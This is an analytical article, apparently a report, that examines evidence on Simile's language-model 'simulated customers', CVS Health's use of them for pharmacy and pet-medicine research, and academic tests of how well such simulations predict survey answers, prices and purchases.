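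Several of the failures that Peng and colleagues found are directly relevant to market research. The agents tended to know things that the people they copied did not, for example about fees and surcharges. They were more relaxed than those people about targeted advertising and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They also did not show two effects that matter to anyone designing a price list. These are the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of a product makes the better version more popular, and the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option.

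The most troubling result for back-tests involved defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. The agents reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default in a classic published scenario but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data described the classic experiment. A simulation that reproduces famous findings may therefore only be repeating its training data. Back-tests against results a company has never published, such as CVS Health's internal ones, are less prone to this problem.

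### Why the two studies disagree

Peng and colleagues named Simile as a company based on its founders' research. They complained that outsiders could not examine the data from the founders' study or tell how much its interviews overlapped with the test questions. The revised version of the study partly addresses this by listing the 27 overlapping questions and letting academic researchers apply for access to individual survey responses, though not to the interviews.

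Park and colleagues also ran their critics' tests on their own agents. One test checked whether agents resembled their participants more than they resembled a model that knew nothing about the person. Agents based on demographics failed, matching the uninformed model 75% of the time and the participant 61%. Agents based on interviews and surveys passed, matching the uninformed model 64% of the time and the participant 73%. The simple agents showed the same faults as in the Columbia study, which partly replicates its result, but the tests also show that a richer record can reduce those faults.

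A newer model may explain some of the difference, but the Columbia team also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of the alternatives it tried raised the average correlation above 0.232. The questions probably matter more. In the founders' study, survey-based agents predicted one answer in the General Social Survey from the same person's other answers in that survey, and many of those questions cover related subjects. The Columbia researchers asked their agents about new situations. Their participants were also hard to predict by any method. Even a conventional statistical model trained on 650 people's answers to the same new question had a correlation below 0.29.

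The two groups also calculated their headline correlations differently. Park and colleagues mostly measured how well agents predicted the differences among one person's answers. On the personality test, for example, the interview agents' correlation of 0.83 means that they were good at telling which of a participant's five traits were high and which were low. When the researchers compared participants with one another on each trait, the correlation was 0.56. The same comparison for the money games gave 0.11, while participants' own choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. Comparing people with one another is more useful to a company that wants to know who will buy, and by that measure the founders' results look closer to Columbia's.

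Agents in the Columbia study faced unfamiliar questions, so its results are more relevant to a company with a new product. The founders' study is more relevant to a company tracking attitudes that its panel has already discussed at length. Neither study tested Simile's commercial model, and both used only American participants. Only 2.3% of the founders' sample had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

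### Simile's claim of 85% to 99%

By July 2026, Simile was quoting higher figures. The Star reported that Mihika Kapoor, Simile's head of product, said its responses were between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the scenario and the population surveyed. The article did not say how Simile had measured accuracy.

The article did say that Simile built its initial model by interviewing 1,000 people for two hours each, which sounds like the founders' study. But Park and colleagues state that nobody has used their interviews or agents commercially, and that participants consented only to academic research. Either the article confused the university's work with the company's, or Simile conducted similar interviews of its own. Either way, a buyer cannot treat the published study as a test of the product.

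The meaning of the range depends on the measure used. If the range is the share of individual answers that agents match exactly, even 85% is higher than the 79.5% rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Simile could still reach 85% on easier questions. For example, if 95% of people say they have heard of a brand, always predicting "yes" is 95% accurate.

If the range refers to normalized accuracy, its lower end equals the 2024 result, and its upper end is well above the 92% that the founders' best agents reached without special training. That would be an impressive improvement, although giving the most common answer might account for 75 points of the score.

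Simile may instead be comparing whole groups, as Park did when he described a total variation distance below 0.15 as strong evidence. Subtracting 0.15 from 1 gives 85%, the bottom of Kapoor's range, though this may be a coincidence. A score of 99% would then mean a distance of 0.01. Two random samples of 1,000 people typically differ by about 0.03 on a five-option question such as the one about bottled tea, so a simulation could not regularly score 99% on such questions against a human survey of ordinary size unless nearly everyone gave the same answer.

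Simile also has not said how many tests the range is based on, who chose them, or whether 85% was the worst single result or the worst average for a type of question. It is unclear whether the model had trained on similar questions or on the results themselves. A client could ask how well a simple demographic simulation, or always guessing the most common answer, scored on the same tests. It could also ask how often the agents picked the winner when two product ideas were close, because a high average score can hide mistakes on those decisions.

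## What has CVS Health done with its simulated customers?

The fullest account of Simile's product in use is CVS Health's 2026 white paper, written by its head of customer experience, Srikant Narasimhan. Park told Sequoia Capital that Narasimhan had read the founders' research and wanted to use it at CVS, where his team could test only a limited number of questions on real people. Narasimhan's cousin knew Park and introduced them.

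IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) reported on March 10, 2026 that CVS's venture arm had invested in Simile. The venture arm may have been one of the unnamed investors in the February round, or it may have invested separately. Neither the white paper nor the summary that CVS Health (2026) posted on February 20 mentions that CVS had, or would soon have, a financial interest in Simile.

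### How many agents does CVS have?

CVS's simulations are based on 2.9 million responses from 400,000 participants, or only about seven per person, while each agent in the Columbia study was based on more than 500 answers. Narasimhan told IT Brew that CVS's responses came from interviews moderated by AI, which is hard to reconcile with their match to the academic dataset.

Published counts of the agents range from 65,000 to 400,000. One of the earliest appeared in Gizmodo's *An AI Company Apparently Inspired by ‘the Sims’*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal profile of Simile.

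| Date in 2026 | Source | Number of agents at CVS |
|---|---|---|
| February | Gizmodo | About to reach 100,000 |
| March | IT Brew | More than 100,000 |
| April | Narasimhan, on Becker's Health IT podcast | More than 100,000, with hopes for 300,000 or more |
| July | CVS Health press release | 65,000 "active" |
| July | The Star and The Next Web | 400,000, used the year before |

The two news outlets in the last row probably mistook participants for agents, since CVS uses the 400,000 figure only for participants. CVS has not explained why its July figure is lower than Narasimhan's in April. The word "active" may exclude agents that are out of date or not in use.

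The difference in size matters less than it seems. In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people, the margin of error from sampling is about three percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. But a larger panel of agents doesn't correct mistakes the agents share. Its main advantage is in studying small groups. If 1% of customers have a certain condition, a panel of 100,000 would include about 1,000 of them.

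### Why patients stop taking their medicine

CVS's most detailed example is about adherence, or taking medicine as prescribed. Its earlier research had linked adherence to patients' experience of the pharmacy but had not established which parts mattered most. Narasimhan's researchers first checked that the agents reproduced known patterns. They then divided the agents simulating people who take long-term medication into segments and ran a MaxDiff study.

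MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference scaling", is a survey method that forces people to choose between options. If a pharmacy asks patients to rate ten features of its service, many will call nearly all of them important. In a MaxDiff survey, patients instead see perhaps four features at a time and pick the most and least important. If a patient shown features A, B, C and D picks A as most important and D as least, the researcher knows the order of every pair except B and C. Patients then repeat the exercise with other combinations until each feature has appeared several times.

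A simple way to score a feature is:

score = (times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) ÷ times shown

Suppose that a survey shows "easy refills" 300 times, and respondents choose it as most important 90 times and as least important 30 times. Its score is 60 ÷ 300, or 0.20. If "trust in the pharmacy" gets 180 and 15 in the same number of showings, it scores 0.55 and ranks higher. (These numbers are invented, as CVS did not publish its scores.)

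Among CVS's agents, trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medications correctly ranked highest. Convenience, including easy refills and the experience of picking up a prescription, came next. CVS said the work took hours rather than the usual weeks.

CVS described a "clear separation" between the features, but agents would tend to produce one even if real patients were more divided. The agents of Simile's founders were more alike and more consistent than people, and in a MaxDiff study, more consistent answers lead to larger gaps between the scores.

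MaxDiff also ranks only the features on the list, and one of them always comes first, even if none would persuade a patient to refill a prescription. CVS did not publish its list, so readers can't tell whether it included price, a well-known reason for skipping medicine.

The researchers then questioned agents simulating patients who were not taking their medicine as prescribed. The answers pointed to confusing instructions, anxiety about the timing of refills and bad experiences with service. Narasimhan told Becker's Health IT podcast that most of the findings on adherence, such as fear of side effects, were what CVS had always seen. He said the new finding was that patients worried about starting a medicine and later being unable to get it. He told Fierce Healthcare that the potential stress of refills was enough to stop some people from starting treatment.

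This is the best example of the agents giving CVS a new idea. Narasimhan said operational data from real customers supported it, though he gave no figures. Such data might show late refills or calls to a pharmacy, but a late refill can also be due to cost, forgetfulness or a change in the doctor's plan. The finding suited CVS, which was already building digital tools to make refills easier, and Narasimhan said it gave his team more confidence in those tools. That gives CVS a reason to test the finding on patients before relying on it.

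### Six pet-medicine concepts in three days

CVS also used agents to prepare for a national launch of pet prescriptions. Its researchers questioned agents simulating pet owners and identified four insights about the owners' emotional motives. They turned these into six concepts and tested how strongly each appealed to the agents, whether the agents would share it and how well it fitted the CVS brand. The process took three days. CVS estimated that ordinary research would have taken several rounds over two to three months, but it did not run the two methods side by side.

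Narasimhan said one insight was that owners see giving a pet its medicine as an act of devotion rather than a chore. Gizmodo's response was "Huge if true." A second result, more useful for writing advertisements, was that emotional messages alone were not enough for the agents. The messages also had to show that CVS could obtain prescriptions from vets and understood the medicines and their side effects.

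That is sensible advice, but a marketing team might have reached it without a simulation. The process was also circular, because the same agents supplied the insights and judged the concepts based on them. If the agents exaggerate how sentimental pet owners are, that error will affect both steps. Testing the six concepts on a few hundred real pet owners would have exposed such an error.

CVS wrote that the project yielded concepts "with a higher likelihood of driving prescription fills". Nobody could have known whether this was true when the white paper came out, because the pet service had not yet launched. CVS Health announced on July 29, 2026 that pet medications were available at its pharmacies. The company can now compare the simulation's results with sales, ideally by running the winning message in some areas and a losing one in others.

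### Combining about 50 past studies

For its third project, CVS wanted ideas for increasing its prescription business. Its earlier research was scattered across reports on different groups of patients, so it added the results of about 50 past studies to its agents. Researchers could then ask the agents how emotions, habits and experiences of service might combine in each group. They looked for needs that kept coming up and areas where the answers remained uncertain, and used the results to decide which questions to ask real people next.

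CVS called this "effectively" a meta-analysis, which is misleading. In a meta-analysis, researchers choose studies by stated rules, extract the size of the effect from each and average them, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. They also calculate how much the results vary between studies. CVS described none of these steps. Its project was closer to a searchable archive that can also answer questions nobody asked in the original research.

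Such an archive could be valuable to a large company that forgets what it has already learned, but it can't independently support the studies inside it. If an old survey found that patients dislike automated calls, and agents that contain the survey give the same answer, CVS still has only one piece of evidence. The white paper doesn't name any unmet need that the project uncovered, so outsiders can't judge how well it worked.

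### Four stages, from surveys to whole markets

CVS divides its program into four stages. Each adds something to the simulation, beginning with time, then conversation, then a market or a place.

| Stage | What the agents do | Status at CVS in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Static | Answer surveys and judge concepts at one moment | In regular use |
| 2. Dynamic | Go through a service over days or weeks and revise their opinions | Used to study access to pharmacists, waiting times and clear messages |
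| 3. Multi-agent | Talk to one another, for example as patient and pharmacist | Early work in selected areas |
| 4. World | Act in a simulated market with competitors and a network of stores | Planned for the coming year |

All three projects above belong mainly to the first stage. In the second stage, CVS tested different schedules of reminders, educational materials and insurance benefits to find combinations that made agents more inclined to refill a prescription. It measured the agents' intentions, so the gap between what people say and what they do remains.

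Other accounts suggest that the second stage was less advanced than CVS implied. In March, Narasimhan told IT Brew that CVS had used its agents for research and planned to use them more for what he called dress rehearsals, in which the agents try a service before real customers do. In July, The Star reported that Park still planned to develop dynamic simulations. CVS may have been using an early version, but the white paper doesn't describe any second-stage study in enough detail to tell.

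In the third stage, CVS had begun to test changes to the wording and order of important messages before its staff used them with customers. The white paper says companies can also use this stage to rehearse investors' questions, for example, but doesn't say that CVS has done so. The fourth stage would cover questions such as how competitors might respond to a new service, or how closing stores would change where patients get care. CVS said these simulations would rank the options but not replace research with real people. Its later announcements about the agents don't mention the fourth stage.

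### Where are the results on stocking and display?

Besides the stocking trial Simile mentioned in February, CVS planned to ask its enlarged panel about store layouts and new product designs, according to Gizmodo.

CVS has published no result from this work, which is Simile's most concrete retail example and still has no public evidence behind it. The white paper covers medicines, messages and service, and its closest reference to shops is the plan to simulate changes to the store network. In March, Narasimhan gave IT Brew messaging and product testing as his examples. The trial may have continued in private, or CVS may have found the agents more useful elsewhere.

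CVS is unusually well placed to test its agents' predictions because it has about 9,000 pharmacies. It could ask the agents to choose between two displays, install each in 100 randomly selected stores and compare sales. Repeating this for 20 or 30 pairs would show how often the agents pick the display that sells more.

### What does "up to 95%" mean?

CVS reported that in internal tests its agents reproduced known findings with agreement rates of "up to 95%", but it didn't give an average or a worst result. Narasimhan gave IT Brew a range of 85% to 95% when comparing the simulations with traditional studies. Neither he nor the white paper explained what counted as agreement. Agreement could mean that the agents gave the same answers as people, ranked the options in the same order or led researchers to the same conclusion.

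Suppose CVS checked 20 conclusions from past research and the agents reproduced 19, or 95%. If 14 of the 20 were obvious, such as that patients prefer shorter waits, a language model with no customer data could get those right, guess half of the other six correctly and score 85%. The agents would then have reproduced only two more conclusions than the model. Even if the 20 conclusions were chosen at random, reproducing 19 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%.

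The agents may also be repeating findings that CVS gave them, because CVS adjusts them using its past research and may then test them on the same studies. A fair back-test would score the agents only on studies that were not used to adjust them, but CVS did not say whether it does this. Narasimhan said that CVS also tests against third-party studies, though the language model may have been trained on any that are public.

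Forecasts made before a study begins avoid both problems. CVS wrote that its simulations had also predicted "the direction and relative magnitude" of new results before the research took place. This is the white paper's most promising claim, and it fits Park and colleagues' finding that agents rank effects in roughly the right order but exaggerate their size. However, CVS gave no examples and did not say how many forecasts it had made or how many had failed.

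The white paper also cites the founders' figure of 85%, which came from Stanford's agents, not CVS's. It advises companies to report accuracy separately for each customer segment, but gives no such breakdown for CVS. A breakdown would matter most for people who are hard to recruit, such as patients with weakened immune systems, because CVS wants to use agents to hear from them. But checking those agents requires answers from the same kind of patients, so CVS is likely to know least about how accurate they are.

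### When does CVS still ask real people?

CVS's rule is to base high-stakes decisions on live studies. It uses agents to screen ideas and reserves research with real people for the most promising ones. Narasimhan told Becker's Health IT podcast that CVS will always have to talk to customers, partly to catch emerging problems. Agents built from past interviews can't reveal problems that began later, such as an outage of the pharmacy's app.

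Screening is a reasonable use for an imperfect tool. The live study will reveal the error if the agents like a bad idea, but CVS drops the ideas they reject and never finds out if any were good. To estimate how often the agents reject good ideas, CVS could test a few rejected ideas, chosen at random, with real customers. The white paper doesn't mention such a test.

Narasimhan tells his team to investigate an unexpected answer before dismissing it, which he told Fierce Healthcare may require going back to real consumers. This protects CVS from ignoring a discovery such as the worry about refills. But an answer that matches what the team already believes can also be wrong, and the team is less likely to check it.

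CVS attaches a confidence score, from 0 to 100%, to results to help managers decide how much to trust them. Each organization sets a threshold according to the risk it will accept. A manager might act on a score of 60% when choosing an email's subject line but want 90% before changing an insurance benefit.

CVS's score is meant to be the chance that an answer is right. CVS compares it to a p-value, but scientists use an agreed calculation to get a p-value, and it describes how unusual the data would be if there were no real effect. CVS's score needs checking against reality. Of every 100 results with a score of 80%, about 80 should turn out to be correct. CVS has not published such a comparison. Simile was still planning its own confidence model in July, so the score is probably a work in progress.

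### Speed, but no published outcomes

CVS's evidence is strongest on speed. Narasimhan told IT Brew that a traditional study takes four to six weeks, and that agents can complete a small one in 15 to 30 minutes. This is believable, since software can question agents as soon as they exist. The comparison excludes the time needed to recruit and interview the participants, which CVS can spread over many studies, and the time for any live study that follows.

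The white paper does not report any effect on sales, adherence or the number of prescriptions filled. CVS wrote that it used simulated comparisons with grocery stores and other large retailers to choose which pilot projects to run, but it did not publish the pilots' results. It could measure adherence from pharmacy records, which show when patients collect their medicine, instead of relying on stated intentions. If CVS offered the refill changes suggested by the agents to a random half of eligible patients, comparing the two halves after six months would show whether the changes worked.

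In April, CVS Health (2026) announced that the agents had won a silver prize at the American Business Awards, and that a separate AI system that handles approvals and insurance claims had won a gold. CVS quoted judges' comments on both. One praised the claims system's financial and operational returns. Those on the agents praised their originality and use of consented data but didn't mention a measured result.

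On July 30, CVS Health (2026) announced that the agents had won another prize, for best use of AI at the US Customer Experience Awards. The judges had assessed the companies' own entries, and CVS released no outcome data with the announcement. On November 17, CVS Health listed the April silver among the year's awards, again without results from the program.

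## Can simulated customers predict what real customers will buy?

Predicting what customers will buy can mean several things, and a simulation that manages one may fail at another. A company planning to launch the bottled tea from the earlier example might ask any of these questions:

| Task | Question about the tea | What Simile and CVS have published |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ideas | Do people prefer Concept A or Concept B? | CVS says its simulations correctly forecast the direction and relative size of new results, but gives no examples |
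| Estimating stated demand | What share of people will say they would buy it? | Park's target of a total variation distance below 0.15, but no results |
| Predicting the effect of price | How many buyers will a price of $3 instead of $2 drive away? | No results |
| Forecasting sales | How many bottles will sell in the first year? | No results |

The tasks get harder from top to bottom. As the example of the two teas showed, agents can understate demand for both and still rank them correctly. Predicting the effect of price requires knowing what would happen if only the price changed. Sales also depend on things that customers can't report in advance, such as how many shops will stock the tea and how rivals will respond.

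Simile has not published a test of its commercial model on any of the four tasks, so the evidence comes from other researchers. Most of them built simulated customers from demographics or purchase records rather than interviews.

### When do people buy what they say they will?

Companies have long relied on surveys of what people intend to buy, knowing that people don't always follow through. *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2012) reviews 60 years of research on the gap between intentions and purchases and concludes that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly. Someone who plans to buy a car may lose their job, or the new model may arrive late and get poor ratings. Less often, someone with no plan to buy a car needs one after an accident. People can't foresee such events when they answer a survey, so even an agent that reproduced every answer perfectly would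 get these purchases wrong.

The size of the gap depends partly on the product. *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures* (Kalwani and Silk, 1982) found that purchases of durable goods rose in a straight line with stated intentions. For branded packaged goods, which would include bottled tea, it found a threshold, so the same rise in intentions may predict a larger rise in purchases at some points on the scale than at others. People also tend to overstate how much they would pay, according to the 2021 review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*.

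Forecasters correct for the gap by checking what people they surveyed earlier went on to buy. MarketingProfs, a marketing publication, gives the example of BASES, a forecasting model from the research firm ACNielsen. Suppose that, in past studies of new drinks, 60% of people who said they would definitely buy did so, along with 20% of those who said they probably would and none of the others. (These rates are invented.) In the tea example, 15% of real people chose "definitely" and 30% chose "probably", so the forecast is:

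0.60 × 15% + 0.20 × 30% = 15%

Although 45% of people call themselves likely buyers, the company should expect only 15% to buy. The agents in that example gave 10% and 20%, and applying the same conversion rates to those figures produces a forecast of 10%, a third lower. Agents therefore need their own conversion rates. To calculate them, Simile would have to simulate many products and then track their sales.

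Intentions are still useful when forecasters average several forecasts based on them. Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar (2000) found in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* that this method produced error rates about one-third lower than extending past sales trends did. However, they studied existing products, and a new tea has no sales history to combine with the survey.

### How Simile hopes to close the gap

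Simulations may inherit the gap between what people say and what they do from the text that language models learn from. An article in the trade magazine Quirk's warned that simulations could reproduce the distortions of surveys at scale. To address this, Simile adds life stories, behavioral data and the results of trials.

Park told Sequoia Capital that life stories act as a "translational layer" between attitudes and behavior. These stories cover things like where a participant grew up and which decisions they found difficult. A participant might say they would pay extra for organic tea, while their account of years spent paying off debt suggests otherwise. The idea is plausible, but in the best public test of it, long interviews and surveys did not help the founders' agents predict choices in games played for money.

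Behavioral data such as purchase records address the gap more directly. They are a good guide to what a household will buy again, but they don't cover products that have never been on sale.

Trials can help with new situations because they show what happens when somebody changes a price or a message. But if the pricing studies in Simile's collection mostly asked people what they would hypothetically pay, a model trained on them would learn to overstate what customers will pay, just as survey respondents do.

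### Which product idea will people like best?

The most encouraging evidence comes from concept tests. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. A total of 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy, from 1 to 5. For each person, the researchers, who came from Colgate-Palmolive and the consulting firm PyMC Labs, gave a language model that person's demographics and a slide describing the product, then asked it the same question.

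When the researchers asked for a number, the models nearly always chose 3, whereas most people chose 4 or 5. The researchers then let the models answer in words and converted the answers to ratings with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used these lists to compare each answer with five reference statements, one for each rating, and split the answer among the ratings according to how similar it was to each statement. "I'd probably buy it" might therefore count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

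The researchers scored the results in two ways. To compare the spread of answers, they added up the shares from the lowest rating to the highest, found the largest gap between people and simulated customers, and subtracted it from 1. To test the ranking of concepts, they used:

correlation attainment = correlation of simulated and human averages ÷ correlation between two halves of the human sample

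| Method | Similarity of answers | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a number | 0.26 | about 80% |
| GPT-4o, words converted to ratings | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, words converted to ratings | 0.80 | about 90% |
| The same, without demographics | 0.91 | 50% |

The last row shows that a simulation can give realistic answers and still predict poorly which idea is better. People gave the 57 concepts nearly the same average rating, about 4.0, so simulated customers that liked everything matched the human answers very well. Simile measures accuracy by total variation distance, which could also be small for a simulation with this problem.

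Attainment compares the simulation with a human survey that itself contains chance errors, and like normalized accuracy, it can exceed 100%. An attainment of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the simulation picked the better of two ideas nine times out of ten, but it is still a strong result for ranking. A conventional statistical model trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the other half, while the language model reached 88% without such training.

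The method might do worse on other surveys, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57. They also suspected that it worked because people discuss products such as toothpaste so much online, so a company with an unfamiliar kind of product may not get the same results.

Predicting how much customers will buy is harder. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes a test based on a Chinese survey about small treats that people buy for themselves. An untrained language model picked 300 yuan as the most profitable of seven prices and predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month at that price. The answers of 97 real people implied 0.317. If the survey figure is right, a shop that stocked to meet the model's prediction would have almost three-quarters of its goods left over, though that figure comes from people's answers, not from sales.

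### Why a simulated price test can go wrong

The company can test a price in a simulation by describing the tea, asking the agents whether they would buy it at $2, then changing the price to $3 and asking again. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) showed why this method can fail.

The researchers asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy 40 common supermarket products, each at a random price between zero and twice the usual price. As expected, fewer people said yes at higher prices. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini the same question 50 times for each product and price. As the price increased, the share of simulated customers who said they would buy rose and then fell, even after the researchers excluded the price of zero.

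To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in missing details about the shopping trip. When they raised the price in the prompt, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a later expiration date. In real sales data, these things often go together. A model could also infer that an expensive tea is better or that the shop is charging more in a busy season. In a price experiment, such guesses ruin the comparison because they change more than the price.

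The company wants to know the chance that a customer buys if somebody sets the price to $3, written P(buy | do(price = $3)) in causal inference. The model may instead estimate P(buy | price = $3), the chance among customers who find the tea at $3. These customers may be in more expensive shops, where the alternatives also cost more.

An invented example shows how costly the difference could be. Suppose shoppers compare the company's tea with a rival brand, which costs $2 in half of all shops and $3 in the rest, whatever the company charges. But the model assumes that the rival's price matches the tea's 90% of the time.

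| Price of the tea | Buyers if the rival costs $2 | Buyers if the rival costs $3 | True average | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| $3 | 20% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

Raising the price to $3 would actually cut revenue per 100 shoppers from $120 to $105. The simulation predicts a rise from $104 to $141, so the company makes the wrong decision, even though the model exactly captures how shoppers respond to each pair of prices.

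Adding detail to the prompt helped only up to a point. Giving the simulated customers demographics improved the results without fixing them. When Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. In another test, the researchers used the same panel as Peng and colleagues and increased the number of personal traits in stages from 14 to 30. The error fell at first and then rose, possibly because the model gave too much weight to whatever was in the prompt. Simile's long records could cause the same problem in a price test.

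A better remedy was to describe the experiment. The researchers told the model that a survey had drawn the price at random from a certain range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know this. They called this "unblinding". It reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human answers and tested it on types of product that were not in the training data:

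| Average error, in percentage points | Experiment not described | Experiment described |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Trained on the price survey | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Trained on the price survey and Amazon purchases | 23.3 | 12.0 |

(In the last two rows, the description was either absent from both the training and the test or present in both.)

The bottom row matters most for Simile, which also trains on a mixture of trials and purchase records. Adding ordinary purchases made the price predictions much worse unless the model was given a description of which data came from an experiment. Simile has not said how it labels its data, or whether its agents receive that description when a client tests a price. An error of 11 or 12 points is still large for a pricing decision, and it was measured against what people said they would do, not their actual purchases.

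### Tests against real purchases

In 2026, several researchers compared simulated customers with people who had spent their own money. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) built simulated shoppers from 39 weeks of American households' grocery records. The simulated shoppers planned each trip and chose products from pictures of shelves. The study then compared the simulated shoppers' baskets with what 300 of the households bought over the next 14 weeks.

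On average, a type of product in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of that household's later trips. For products from one of the household's real earlier trips, the figure was 28.8%. The simulation was therefore realistic, but on this measure a supermarket with a loyalty card scheme could do about as well without a language model.

The language model added more when the shoppers had no household records, only a description and the average purchases of their age group. In two samples, the simulated differences between groups, such as richer and poorer households, had correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the real ones. A statistical model trained on 383 households had a correlation of 0.13. In Taiwanese data, customers who lived far from the shop bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those nearby, and the simulation predicted 1.30.

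Kim and colleagues also changed the prices of half the products by 20%. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.09, meaning a 1% price rise would cut the quantity sold by about 1.09%. These shoppers could see the prices of competing products on the shelf, unlike GPT-4o-mini in the supermarket survey, so the models had to infer less.

The estimate lies between two benchmarks from real markets, −0.70 for items at Walmart and an average of −2.62 across published studies. But that range is too wide to guide a pricing decision. A 10% price rise would increase revenue by about 2% at an elasticity of −0.70 and reduce it by about 19% at −2.62. To be useful, a simulation would have to predict the elasticity of a particular product.

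With pictures, some models also made the error of favoring whichever product the researchers labeled A, which multiplied its odds of being chosen by up to 8.8. A company comparing packages would have to shuffle the labels or correct for this preference.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, worked with online sales of 100 pairs of trousers at the clothing chain H&M. They divided customers into 50 types and asked GPT-5-mini how likely each type was to buy each pair at different prices. For one pair of skinny jeans, the model gave a frequent buyer of trousers a 95% chance of buying at $11.99 and 64% at $19.99. Hardly any product sells to most of the people who see it, so the researchers used real sales of 60 of the products to correct the probabilities:

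log-odds of buying = *a* + *b* × log-odds given by the model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of buying and the chance of not buying. Changing *a* raises or lowers all the probabilities, while *b* stretches or shrinks the differences between them without changing their order. For example, with *a* = −5 and *b* = 1, 95% becomes 11% and 64% becomes 1%.

On the other 40 products, the corrected simulation's predictions of daily sales were off by an average of 1.38 items. The uncorrected simulation was off by 1.44, as was a simpler model that didn't use a language model to simulate customers. The simulation's ranking of products and prices therefore contained some useful information, but it reduced the error by only about 4%, and only after the researchers had fitted the simulation to real sales. Their data also left out days on which a product sold nothing.

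Huang and Wang reported that their method could find prices earning over 90% of the best possible revenue from fewer than three sales figures per product, on average. But H&M's records can't show what would have happened at other prices, so the researchers used their own simulation to work that out. The test shows that the method can find good prices from little sales data if the simulation is accurate, but it doesn't show whether those prices would work in a shop.

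Another option is to train a model on purchases, as *MALLES* (2026) did with transaction data. In 1,000 real cases, its model predicted which products customers chose and how many they ordered better than four other simulators based on language models. A company would also need to know whether it beats an ordinary sales forecast.

Simulated customers also tend to be too interested. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, many of them parents seeking a match for a child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen stopped each conversation at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one.

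The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who eventually paid. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that the simulated customer could lose interest reduced the average error, but made the simulations of people who went on to buy too negative.

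Chen's simulated customers had only a demographic profile and the conversation so far, so agents based on interviews might do better. Still, a company that tests a sales pitch on simulated customers who rarely walk away will think the pitch works better than it does. Simile could check whether its agents have this problem by reporting their accuracy separately for people who bought a product and people who didn't.

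### Why not test on real customers?

Sonya Huang objected to Park that a company could run real advertisements and count the clicks. Her objection is strongest when the company has a few finished ideas and can reach its customers online. If one advertisement gets clicks from 2.0% of viewers and another from 2.5%, the company needs to show each to about 14,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a small campaign, and it measures behavior directly, although a click is not a purchase. An online shop can do better by selling the product at two randomly assigned prices, which avoids both the say-do gap and the confounding in the price experiment.

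Park's argument about scale becomes convincing when a company has many ideas to test. Testing 1,000 advertisements on 14,000 viewers each would take 14 million viewers, and the company may not want to show the public 1,000 unfinished ideas. A simulation can shorten the list. But the more ideas it scores, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of an error in its score, so the company should test the best ten or so on real people instead of launching the top one immediately.

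Whether Park is right about representativeness depends on who the company's customers are. Advertisements on Facebook will miss many people who matter to a pharmacy chain, but they may reach the right people for a brand that sells through Facebook. Simile can choose panel members who match a population by age or income. With either method, though, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who decline.

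Park's third argument is about interactions between products. He gave Sequoia Capital the example of a car company whose new electric model sells well but changes how people see its other cars. A short advertising trial would miss that effect. A simulation could explore it, but nobody has published evidence that Simile's agents can predict it. To test such a prediction, the carmaker would need to follow sales of all its models after the launch.

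## Can Simile predict what analysts will ask on an earnings call?

S&P Global's *Questioning the Answers* (2025) says that when analysts on an earnings call ask about a topic missing from the executives' prepared remarks, it may suggest that the executives overlooked the topic or chose to avoid it. News of the results also spreads quickly. Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, told the talk show TBPN in February 2026 that trading software may start selling shares soon after a company reports, and that other software then rewrites the headlines to explain the fall. Executives who have rehearsed have a better chance of correcting that explanation on the call.

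### Why some questions are easy to guess

Sell-side analysts typically ask the questions, as *How do analysts gather information about the firms they follow* explains. They work for banks and brokers, and many follow the same company for years. Anyone can read transcripts of their past questions. A company's results also suggest topics. For example, a drinks company whose tea sales fell by 10% can expect someone to ask why. *Generating Multiple Questions from Presentation Transcripts* (Juan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) quotes three questions from an Apple call in fiscal 2022, about gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products), prices and capital spending. These topics would be sensible guesses for almost any manufacturer.

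The company also chooses which analysts get to speak. *Modeling financial analysts' decision making* (2019) found that analysts who were optimistic about the company tended to get their turn earlier, and asked questions that were more positive, more concrete and less about the past. An analyst's published opinion of the company is therefore a clue to the tone of their question, but not its topic.

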